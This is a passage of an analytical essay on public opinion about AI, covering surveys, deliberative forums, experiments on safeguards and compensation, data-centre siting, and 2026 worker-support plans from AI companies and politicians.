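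Knowledge also went with more distrust of the industry. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 64% thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who knew hardly anything. Most of the second group said they didn't know enough to judge. If they learned more, many might well move from having no opinion to distrust. (These are people's own ratings of their knowledge, and some of them are surely wrong.)

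Education is another rough measure of how well people understand AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. The share who saw a high risk to society was 48% or 49% at every level of education, but support for industry funding of AI research rose from 39% among people with no more than a high-school education to 61% among graduates. Graduates might be more supportive because they understand AI better. However, support also rose with income, from 46% in households earning under $35,000 to 68% in those earning $200,000 or more, so graduates may instead be more supportive because they expect to benefit more from AI.

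### Experts and the public

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, which at first seems like strong evidence for the knowledge-deficit explanation. Stanford HAI compares two Pew surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 experts. Pew counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, and said their work related to AI.

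| Expect AI to have a positive impact over 20 years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Better information could explain some of this. The experts presumably know of medical uses that most people have never heard of. They also aren't positive about AI in every area, since they are nearly as pessimistic as the public about its effect on elections.

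On employment, the two groups disagree less about the facts than they appear to in the table. More experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (39%) than to increase it (19%), as did more of the public (64% and 5%). An expert can consistently believe that there will be fewer jobs and that AI will improve the ones that remain. That view is easier to hold if she expects to have one of those jobs. More information would not change the fact that her stake in the outcome differs from a call-centre worker's.

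The experts also chose their field. People who thought in 2015 that AI would do great harm were probably less likely to build careers in it, so a survey of conference speakers would tend to miss them.

If the public came to share the experts' beliefs, it might worry more about the pace of AI development, which most Americans already think is too fast. Stanford HAI also reports on a forecasting panel in which experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. When the two groups' forecasts of AI's capabilities differed, the public's was slower 71% of the time.

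I would read the table differently if the experts had included people who know AI well but don't make a living from it, such as labour economists.

### Who takes part in deliberative forums

Deliberative forums give information about AI to people who do not work in the field. The organisers recruit a group that resembles the population, let it hear evidence and question experts, and ask its members what they think after discussion.

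Meta ran one such forum in November 2025 with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has developed a method called Deliberative Polling. Over video, 319 Americans discussed frontier AI and wearable devices, mainly AI glasses, a product Meta sells. They received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, that set out arguments for and against each proposal. They then alternated between small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers, and sessions with competing experts.

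The same month, the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly over four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and got 734 replies to a questionnaire. Of those who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend, and a weighted lottery picked 40 who roughly matched the population in age, sex and education, with a spread of political views. The centre and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for the assembly. The main speaker, Marcel Salathé, came from the centre, and two members of parliament and a speaker from the organisation CH++ also took part.

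A third assembly met in Snohomish County, Washington, in spring 2026, after news reports about local officials using ChatGPT. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Twenty-nine residents then spent about 40 hours over three weekends considering how the county should use AI. The county council had agreed beforehand to respond to their recommendations.

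Even careful recruitment can't remove self-selection. YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans for an earlier Meta forum in October 2023, and 393 of them took part (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). People who give up a weekend to discuss AI are probably more curious about it than other people, and weighting the results by age and education doesn't correct for that.

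### How discussion changed their views

Participants generally became more favourable to AI. In the 2025 Meta forum, the share who saw a positive impact rose from 38.2% to 47.2% across three combined questions about AI's effect on people's everyday life, work and personal life (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The 39 participants who filled in the Swiss assembly's exit survey also reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI.

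Participants became more favourable to AI even as they became more aware of its faults. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants agreeing that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points, while the share who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. This counts against the simplest form of Baker's argument, that hearing about AI's problems turns people against it. Chang and colleagues also found that users and non-users of chatbots generally moved in the same direction. However, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% during the forum, so some of the change may have come from trying a chatbot rather than from discussion.

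The gains look modest beside the change in public opinion between the two American forums. After briefings, expert sessions and debate, the 2025 participants were less positive (47.2%) than the 2023 participants had been before theirs began (49.8%). The comparison is rough because the forums had different people and topics, and the earlier one asked specifically about generative AI. But if it is roughly right, the events of those two years lowered opinion more than the 2025 forum raised it among the few hundred people who attended.

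Some of the movement might also have happened without any discussion. In 2023 Chang and colleagues compared participants with a control group that only answered the surveys. Among Americans, the two groups changed by significantly different amounts on only four of about three dozen proposals, and chance would produce roughly two such differences. The proposals concerned rules for chatbots, not whether AI is good or bad, so this result doesn't show that the overall gain in favourability was illusory, but it is a reason for caution about attributing every change to deliberation.

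### What participants asked for

As participants grew more positive about AI, they also became more supportive of limits. In the 2025 Meta forum, support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Opposition to glasses that decide when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, largely because participants who had been undecided or neutral came to oppose them. These results don't help a company sell AI glasses, which makes it harder to dismiss the forum as marketing.

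After discussion, the most popular choice was to let people decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, which 67.9% of participants supported. Fewer supported letting governments (38.9%) or companies (23.9%) decide. Participants who distrusted the government doubted both its motives and its ability to enforce rules.

The Swiss participants dealt with social consequences more directly. In the questionnaire beforehand, preventing unemployment and supporting workers received only 9% of the choices for Switzerland's AI priorities, but the assembly made work one of its five main issues. It proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, changes to unemployment insurance, and retraining funded partly by employers' associations and unions. It also called for a federal AI office and an independent audit body. The levy proposal specifies who should pay, unlike most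 statements about AI and jobs. It is not yet a full substantive plan because it has no rate or starting date.

The Snohomish County residents agreed that the county could use AI if people stayed responsible for decisions about rights and benefits, officials disclosed which systems they used, and new uses began as pilot projects with independent checks. An Irish citizens' jury on AI in healthcare had reached a similar position in 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reported that the jury's 24 members called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland" but wanted strong legislation.

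These conditions fit both the substance and trust explanations. Participants wanted particular protections, many of which meant they wouldn't have to take a company's word for something. The setting may have mattered too. In the Swiss questionnaire, 57% had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. People might have been less receptive to the same briefing from OpenAI. The Meta forum doesn't settle this, because Stanford's involvement may have made up for distrust of Meta.

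The agendas, however, favoured conditional acceptance, because a group asked how its county should use AI will naturally produce rules for using it. The forums did not test whether people would accept a nearby data centre or the training of more powerful models. People who want AI development to stop might also have had little reason to spend a weekend taking part.

The forum on AI agents, which involved six companies and 503 people in the United States and India, came closest to showing that a condition could change someone's answer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but open to it with safeguards such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. A company can add an approval step in a software update, whereas the Swiss levy would need legislation, so the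 people who proposed it could not know whether they would get it.

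## Surveys and experiments that offer people concrete safeguards or compensation

Participants in the deliberative forums asked for limits on AI and, on average, grew more favourable to it. But people who want a limit may not become more willing to let AI go ahead once that limit is in place. For example, someone who wants AI development to stop may support a tax on AI companies because it would hurt them, and still want development to stop after the tax becomes law.

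Suppose 74 people in 100 favour taxing AI companies to pay for retraining. Without the tax, 35 of the 100 would accept further AI development, and with it 38 would. The policy has 74% support but raises acceptance by only 3 points:

effect on acceptance = share who accept AI with the plan − share who accept AI without it

To measure how a plan affects acceptance of AI, researchers need to ask about acceptance itself, and preferably tell a random half of respondents about the plan first. Most polls about AI policy measure only how popular a plan is.

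### Choosing between regulations

The most careful evidence on the safeguards people want comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare.

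The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen technological innovation or people's safety against AI harms, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

Lundgren and Tallberg summarise the choices with marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is how often people chose proposals that had it, averaged over the proposals' other features. People had to choose one proposal from each pair, so a feature that nobody cared about would score 50%. Proposals for safety scored about 56% and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. People preferred rules written by government to rules written by firms by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same. The choice between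 safety and innovation therefore mattered roughly four times as much as who wrote the rules or how widely they applied.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and people couldn't choose between purposes. The 6 points by which safety exceeded 50% must all come from the other 57% of pairs, where people chose safety about 61% of the time (0.5 + 0.063/0.57).

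Americans, Britons and Germans prefer safety by a wide margin, but the preference is very small in India and China. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and a negative number means people preferred the opposite.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 |
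| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 |

The safety gaps in India and China are small enough to be due to chance, and so are the differences between government and firms in India and South Africa. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Indians and Chinese care more about growth from technology. This would fit the Melbourne survey, in which Chinese respondents were much more accepting of AI than Americans were.

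Trust in technology firms made little difference to whether people wanted regulation. On a seven-point scale, people with high trust in the firms supported regulation 0.13 points more than people with low trust, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true difference could easily be zero. When Lundgren and Tallberg counted only whether people agreed that AI needs regulation, the link was statistically significant, and more trust still went with more support. People who trusted the firms saw AI as less risky (a correlation of −0.37) but supported regulation just as much, so support for regulation is a poor guide to how someone feels about AI companies.

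The experiment also provides little evidence about whether someone accepts AI, because every proposal in it was a regulation. Nobody could choose to stop AI development or to let it continue without rules. Even the least popular combination (innovation, technology firms, national rules) averaged about 4.5 out of 7, above neutral.

"Safety" was also a broad term. Before the workplace questions, respondents read that AI could replace many jobs, so some may have taken safety to include keeping their job. Lundgren and Tallberg offered no retraining, income support or other compensation, and did not say what people would have to give up for the safety they chose.

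### Popular remedies for job loss

When pollsters describe specific economic remedies, large majorities support nearly all of them. Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund four different programmes. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters for another progressive group, Working Families Power. The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the largest transfer of wealth, in a survey reported in The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*.

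| Remedy | Support | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Free training or education for displaced workers | 84% | Working-class voters |
| Rules making companies share AI productivity gains with workers | 79% | Working-class voters |
| Tax on AI companies for job training | 74% | Voters |
| Tax on AI companies for job creation | 74% | Voters |
| Tax on AI companies for unemployment insurance | 70% | Voters |
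| Tax on large companies that replace workers, for an unemployment fund | 69% | Working-class voters |
| Transfer of half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | Adults |
| Tax on AI companies for a universal basic income | 59% | Voters |

These figures would fall if people had to volunteer their support. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* let 1,000 adults select any number of seven requests for policymakers. Only 37.3% selected free retraining and 36.3% easier access to unemployment benefits. The most popular request, a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans, got 39.9%. About half as many people pick a retraining programme from a list as agree with one when a pollster describes it. Still, only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

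The wording of the question probably inflated support for another popular proposal. In a Blue Rose Research poll reported by Gizmodo, nearly 60% of Americans preferred help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for technology companies. The poll described the incentives as worth having "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Few people would find that description appealing, yet half of Trump voters still didn't choose the help for workers.

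Support for public ownership looks more robust. TechRadar reported that support for the stock transfer fell from 69% to 64% when the question linked it to Bernie Sanders, who had proposed it, a smaller drop than a polarising sponsor might be expected to cause. JUST Capital, which surveys Americans about corporate behaviour, found that 65% favoured everyone receiving a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create. These respondents may accept AI in return for a share of the profits, or they may resent the companies and want to take their money. None of these pollsters asked respondents which was their reason.

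In Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), 70% of workers earning under $50,000 said they would halt work on any AI that might wipe out large numbers of jobs. A plan for workers would have to overcome that opposition. Describing a guaranteed income for displaced workers to a random half of this group before asking the same question would measure how much the offer changes their answers.

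### Whether pay can replace a job

Even full pay might not compensate everyone for losing a job to AI. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (Pelc, 2025) reports three experiments on this with more than 7,500 Americans. In the first, roughly 2,450 employed people said how willing they would be to leave their job for a monthly cheque equal to their full salary. Among those not told who would pay, 69% leaned towards accepting and a quarter towards refusing.

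Average willingness was higher when the former employer would pay (7.07 out of 10) than when the government would (6.39). Even liberals in the sample preferred payment from the employer. A government plan for displaced workers might therefore be more appealing if it paid through employers, although workers would presumably want assurance that their employer would stay in business.

In the second experiment, 2,092 people considered a government programme that would continue their salary and health insurance. Average willingness to join was 6.86 out of 10 if they had to stop working and 8.17 if they had to halve their hours. Someone who worked only for the money should prefer to stop, so many people evidently want to keep some of their work. This may also explain why Ramamurti found a preference for guaranteed jobs over a basic income in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*.

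Workers whose occupations were easier to automate were more willing to accept compensation. This is encouraging, because they are also the most likely to need it. Summarising earlier research, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) reports that workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation but not necessarily social investment such as retraining, so retraining may be popular mainly with people who don't expect to need it.

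People whose jobs are at risk from AI do not all want the same thing. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, groups people by what work means to them. "Transactional" workers, who work mainly for the pay, expected AI to do more harm to their country's political system than did workers who valued status, community or the work itself. Income support might reassure transactional workers, but it would not replace the colleagues or standing that others would lose. But in the British sample, community-minded workers who expected AI to take their job supported redistribution more than other community-minded workers did, so they may want money as well.

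Pelc asked whether people would take a personal offer, which is different from accepting the automation that made the offer necessary. A lorry driver might take the cheque and still vote to ban self-driving lorries. Other experiments have the opposite gap, measuring opinions of technology or policy without making an offer:

- Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, gave American workers the probability of job loss in their occupation. This changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. The experiment tests whether fear creates demand for compensation, not whether compensation reduces opposition.
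- Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, gave people in four countries information about the costs and benefits of automation. They measured how fair people thought a firm's decision to automate was, which comes close to acceptance. But support for remedies was another outcome, not part of what the firm offered.
- Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI and jobs. They also recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org, a better test of commitment than a survey answer.

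Nobody appears to have combined these designs by promising compensation for AI job losses to a randomly chosen group of respondents and then asking everyone whether AI development should go ahead. The claim that a good plan for workers would reduce the backlash is plausible but has no direct experimental support.

### Conditional support for data centres

Some surveys ask whether people would accept a data centre under specific conditions. The closest to a test of safety policy is the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, in which 57% of likely voters would keep out a local data centre with no AI-specific rules. With guardrails, opposition was 38%, according to the institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*. The guardrails concerned AI, not water or electricity, so some people who oppose a data centre seem to be objecting to what companies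 will do inside it.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised comparison by University of Virginia researchers of reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judged the other facilities on their pros and cons but based their view of data centres on what they thought of the AI industry. This is hard to reconcile with the Gallup breakdown, which attributed only 14% of the opposition to negative views of AI, unless, as Mowshowitz suspects, people don't know their own reasons.

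Better electricity terms also greatly increase support for data centres. *Put Data Centers to Work* (Shah, 2026) reports that the Centre for Net Zero, the research arm of the British energy company Octopus Energy, asked people about three ways of connecting a data centre to the grid. Only 22% supported the standard arrangement, in which upgrading the local grid raises household bills. Support was 43% if the data centre had to lose power before homes did, and 67%, with 12% opposed, if the developer paid for batteries in nearby homes and businesses.

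In focus groups, people were sceptical of cash but described a battery or solar panel as "real money, not vague promises". A battery is harder to take back than an annual payment, so it partly solves the trust problem. It also both protects people from a loss and gives them something valuable, and the survey can't separate these two effects. Octopus sells home energy equipment, so it benefits if developers hear that batteries win support.

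Support for data centres also depends on how they are powered. Climate Power (2026), a clean energy advocacy group, found that supporters outnumbered opponents by 25 points for data centres that ran on clean energy, while opponents led by 16 points for those that ran on fossil fuels. Electrical Review's *Renewables key to data centres receiving public backing* reports that 75% of Britons supported data centres powered by renewables, 40% those powered by nuclear energy and 20% those powered by fossil fuels.

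These questions all leave out residents' doubts about real promises. A person who hears "if it runs on clean energy" will usually answer on the assumption that it will. Residents who told Jasmine Sun "I don't believe them" were rejecting that assumption. The conditional figures are best read as the support a developer could get if everyone believed its promises.

*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a German experiment, comes closer to testing a data centre's terms and its operator together. It reports that people strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. The operator's nationality had a large effect even compared with substantial increases in electricity prices, though the energy source and local impacts also mattered. Reminding people of concerns about digital sovereignty (a country's control over its own technology)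 raised support for more data centres only marginally.

This result is evidence against the framing explanation and fairly good evidence for the other two, because the actual terms and the company behind them both affected support much more than the reminder did. It isn't quite a test of institutional trust, however, because a German might trust Google to keep its promises and still prefer that an American company not control the country's computing.

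### The price of local support

Some researchers have asked people how much money they would want in return for their support. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 Americans, of whom 2,642 did not support a data centre in their area. The survey asked those 2,642 to imagine that a technology company was negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and to say how large the rebate would have to be for them to support the project. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million.

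If respondents meant what they said, a $10,000 rebate would win over half of the non-supporters, who made up about 83% of the sample. Support would then rise from roughly 17% to 59% (17 + 83/2). The researchers estimate that this would cost $240 million in a median-sized county, which is a lot for a town to ask for but not obviously impossible for a company building a multibillion-dollar site.

There are good reasons not to take the answers literally. People had no reason to name the lowest price they would accept, and some may have given a high figure as a way of refusing. Others may have said $10,000 only because the question asked for a number, but would be offended if a company offered it. The median price rose with income, from $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 in those earning over $150,000. A developer looking for the cheapest support would therefore build near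 poorer people, which could make the process look less fair.

### Why payment can reduce acceptance

The best-known study of such an offer comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository in the early 1990s. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents door to door whether they would accept the repository, and about half said yes. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) notes that people generally agreed even though they thought the repository might be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes. Many apparently felt a duty to take the waste because it had to go somewhere.

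Frey and Oberholzer-Gee then asked the same residents whether they would accept the repository if the Swiss parliament compensated everyone in the host community. In their 1997 paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives*, 50.8% of 305 residents accepted the repository without payment and 24.6% accepted it with payment, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). In another survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference.

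Economists normally expect people to supply more of something when the price rises. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, argues that crowding out is the only effect that systematically works the other way. Payment displaces the civic motive that made people willing to help, or makes the request look like a bribe. One can write a resident's decision as a sum:

value of accepting = civic motive + payment − expected harm

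Suppose a resident's civic motive is worth 6 to her and the expected harm is 5. The total is +1, so she accepts. Offering her a payment worth 2 makes her feel she is selling something instead of doing her duty, so her civic motive drops to 2. The total is now 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, and she refuses.

Her civic motive may instead be unchanged. She may reason that nobody would offer so much money for a harmless facility, and raise her estimate of the harm from 5 to 9. The total is then 6 + 2 − 9, which is also −1, so we can't tell from the fall in acceptance which of these happened. Larger offers didn't reduce acceptance further, but that doesn't rule out people taking money as a sign of danger. A larger offer is also worth more, so the added worry and the added value could have cancelled out.

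If people see payment as a bribe, a company should offer something that serves the whole community, or let residents propose the terms. If they see it as a warning of harm, independent safety information might be enough. Researchers could distinguish these reactions by asking people how much harm they expect before and after the offer.

The study has weaknesses as a guide to compensation in general. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked the same residents both questions instead of comparing randomly chosen groups with and without an offer. Some people may have said yes at first because it seemed the respectable answer to give an interviewer, and mentioning money may have made it easier to refuse. But the drop in acceptance was large and occurred in both surveys.

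*The old lady visits your backyard* (Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, 1996) reported that people rejected bribes and lost public spirit, but it also proposed that a "compensation cycle" could eventually win the support of host communities. In the later data-centre surveys, people responded well to home batteries and most named a price, which also suggests that benefits can raise acceptance.

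Offers of payment may be less likely to crowd out support for data centres than for nuclear waste repositories, because there is less goodwill to lose. Half of Wolfenschiessen's residents were willing to host the repository for nothing. Fewer than one in five Americans support a local data centre, and probably few of them see hosting one as a civic duty, the motive that payment would crowd out. Payment could still look like a bribe and turn mild opponents into determined ones, which a survey that counts only supporters would miss.

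### Which terms matter most

Protection from loss has the strongest support among the terms that people have considered for data centres. Support was 21 points higher when homes had priority over the data centre for power, even though this gave residents nothing new. Fewer people think of the local prosperity that developers traditionally offer. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found that 58.8% would have higher energy or water prices on their mind, while 27.1% mentioned jobs and 26.7% tax revenue. Developers would probably do better to guarantee that people's bills won't rise than to promise them jobs.

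Safety rules come close behind, with opposition 19 points lower when they applied. They are also the only one of these terms with evidence from beyond data centres: in most of the countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people clearly preferred safety to innovation. I would not read much into the gap between 21 and 19 points, because the figures come from different organisations that asked different people about different things, and both organisations had an interest in the answer.

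Money is the least predictable of these offers. A $10,000 rebate might win over half of a town's opponents, or it might offend them, as an offer of payment offended people in Wolfenschiessen. Compensation for lost work looks safer than payment for consent because it replaces something a person has lost. Even so, a quarter of Pelc's respondents leaned towards refusing compensation equal to their full salary.

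Fair process is the hardest to rank because researchers have barely tested it for AI. The Swiss work suggests that it matters but can't replace a sensible decision. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, found that people accepted a lottery for siting nuclear waste only if it chose among efficient options. Frey also argued that voting in referendums strengthens civic virtue, the motive that payment may weaken. If that holds for data centres, residents might respond better to the same payment if they had voted on the terms than if they had read about them in a company's announcement.

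## Plans published by AI companies and governments, and the public response

Between April and July 2026, AI companies and American politicians published a series of plans for people who lose work or income to AI. Surveys use hypothetical offers to test whether a good offer makes people more willing to accept AI. Real plans could provide better evidence. But most of what the companies published is advice to governments, and the programmes they fund themselves are small. The table compares seven plans on the points that make a plan substantive.

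| Plan | Harm it addresses | Who would pay | What starts it | Who could enforce it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy ideas | Lost income, concentrated wealth | Governments and AI companies, no amounts | Some support starts at thresholds, with no figures | Nobody yet | OpenAI was choosing grant recipients in June |
| Anthropic's policy framework | Lost jobs and income | Mainly government, no tax rates | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, or above past peaks | Nobody yet | Published in June |
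| Claude Corps | Weak prospects for new workers | Anthropic, $150 million | Fixed dates | Fellows, for their own pay | First 100 fellows due in October |
| Meta's academy | Shortage of construction workers | Meta, $115 million in the first year | Launch in 2026 | Perhaps graduates, for the promised job | Pilots in four states |
| Raise US | Lost jobs | Companies and foundations, $500 million | Launch in 2026 | Depends on its agreements with states | Announced in June |
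| Sanders's bill | Concentrated wealth and power | AI companies, half of their stock | Passage by Congress | The Treasury | Unlikely to pass |
| Voluntary government stakes | Concentrated wealth | AI companies, perhaps 1% to 5% of their stock | No date | Depends on the contract | Very preliminary talks in July |

### Advice to governments

OpenAI released 20 ideas on 6 April in a 13-page paper. The most prominent is a public wealth fund, a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, leaving policymakers and AI companies to "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund" (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain valuation hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year.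 OpenAI left this formula out of the paper, which would have been much closer to a plan with it.

The four-day week got a lot of attention, including a place in the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). It is one example of what OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls efficiency dividends, where employers turn productivity gains from AI into higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants pilot programmes for the four-day week with no loss of pay. If AI lets an office do five days' work in four, the employer can give everyone Friday off or keep the five-day week and dismiss a fifth of the staff. OpenAI recommends the first option but does not propose requiring it, and a shorter week would not help people who have already lost their jobs.

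OpenAI's own commitments in April were modest. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, and discussions at a new workshop in Washington. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses. It has separately promised $250 million to help workers affected by AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*.

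In June Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework that uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for action. At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic recommends measures such as wage insurance, tax credits for companies that retain and redeploy workers, and investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults. At around 10%, it wants longer unemployment benefits to start automatically and would support rules that slow the replacement of workers. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, Anthropic thinks governments might need new taxes, possibly on AI use, and a universal basic income, but it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case.

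Wage insurance is one of the cheaper ideas. When a worker loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, it covers part of the difference for a limited time. If it covered half, someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance pays for itself, because more people work and fewer claim benefits, but also acknowledges less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

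Agreeing on a trigger in advance is useful because people who disagree about the future can still do it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks talk of a jobs apocalypse is overblown, and Altman has said he was wrong to expect AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by now. If they are right, a promise to pay once unemployment reaches 10% because of AI would cost their companies nothing. Anthropic has proposed the trigger and says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it has not tied a payment of its own to the trigger or named a rate.

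The unemployment rate is also a slow trigger. It was 4.3% in early summer, according to Platformer. In a labour force of about 170 million, nearly 10 million more people would have to be unemployed before it reached 10%. The rate also excludes graduates who give up looking for a first job, although Amodei's best-known warning was about entry-level work. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and the share of people in the labour force, but it sets no thresholds for them.

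Two of Anthropic's recommendations build on programmes Congress has already enacted. One of these programmes opens federal investment accounts for children at birth. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that these accounts can hold only index funds, and proposes letting them hold stakes in AI companies. Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to help someone who loses a job soon.

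Since 1970, the other programme, Extended Benefits, has lengthened unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. It was designed for recessions, but it is closer to a substantive plan than anything the AI companies have published, because the law sets the trigger and obliges the government to pay. Even so, according to Anthropic, the triggers can operate late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

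### Programmes that companies are paying for

Anthropic's clearest commitment is a fellowship programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Corps*, 1,000 people with less than two years of full-time work experience will each spend a year helping a non-profit use AI. Each earns $85,000, so salaries account for $85 million of the $150 million budget. The first 100 fellows were due to start in October 2026, with further groups in March and August 2027. The programme fits Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, but 1,000 one-year posts would make little difference if half of those jobs disappeared.

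Meta's academy addresses a different problem, the company's need for more electricians, welders and fibre technicians to build data centres. Meta's *America’s Workforce Academy* (2026) offers free training, a recognised credential and a guaranteed job. Entrepreneur's *Meta launched a $115 million program to train electricians and plumbers* reports that the course takes five weeks and leads to work on a Meta construction site, and that Meta had just cut 8,000 white-collar jobs to fund AI infrastructure. The academy could be a very good offer for a young person without a trade, but it does little for people who fear losing an office job.

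Meta describes the training as a route to a long-term career, but many of the jobs end when a site is finished. ITPro's *Meta is launching a trades academy to bolster AI infrastructure build-outs* cites a Meta project that would need 1,800 workers to build and only 100 to run. Builders can move to another site while companies keep building, so the graduates' prospects depend on a construction boom that many of their neighbours oppose.

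Raise US, a non-profit led by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, had secured $500 million by late June and hoped to raise $1 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI's foundation, Amazon, Microsoft and Bank of America. It plans to work with four state governments to test wage insurance, incentives for retraining, career coaching and short courses. Raimondo calls it "an independent effort" in The Star's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026), and its policy lab will take no corporate money.

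Retraining may be the least promising of these measures. Axios cites a study of 23 million people in federal workforce programmes, which found that retraining rarely moved workers into jobs less exposed to automation. Anthropic's review of the evidence is more favourable to short courses tied to particular employers, which have significantly raised participants' incomes. Meta's academy is well designed by that standard.

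The pledges by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Raise US add up to about $1.2 billion. Some of that money may be counted twice, because OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic also fund Raise US. The total would pay about 24,000 people a $50,000 wage for one year. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reported that more than 115,000 Americans had lost jobs to AI by early June. That number is uncertain because employers sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but the pledges could not cover even a much lower number.

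### Public stakes in AI companies

Only the companies' shares could provide much more money. On 1 June Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund created from these shares would pay out 5% of its market value each year for direct payments and other measures to raise living standards.

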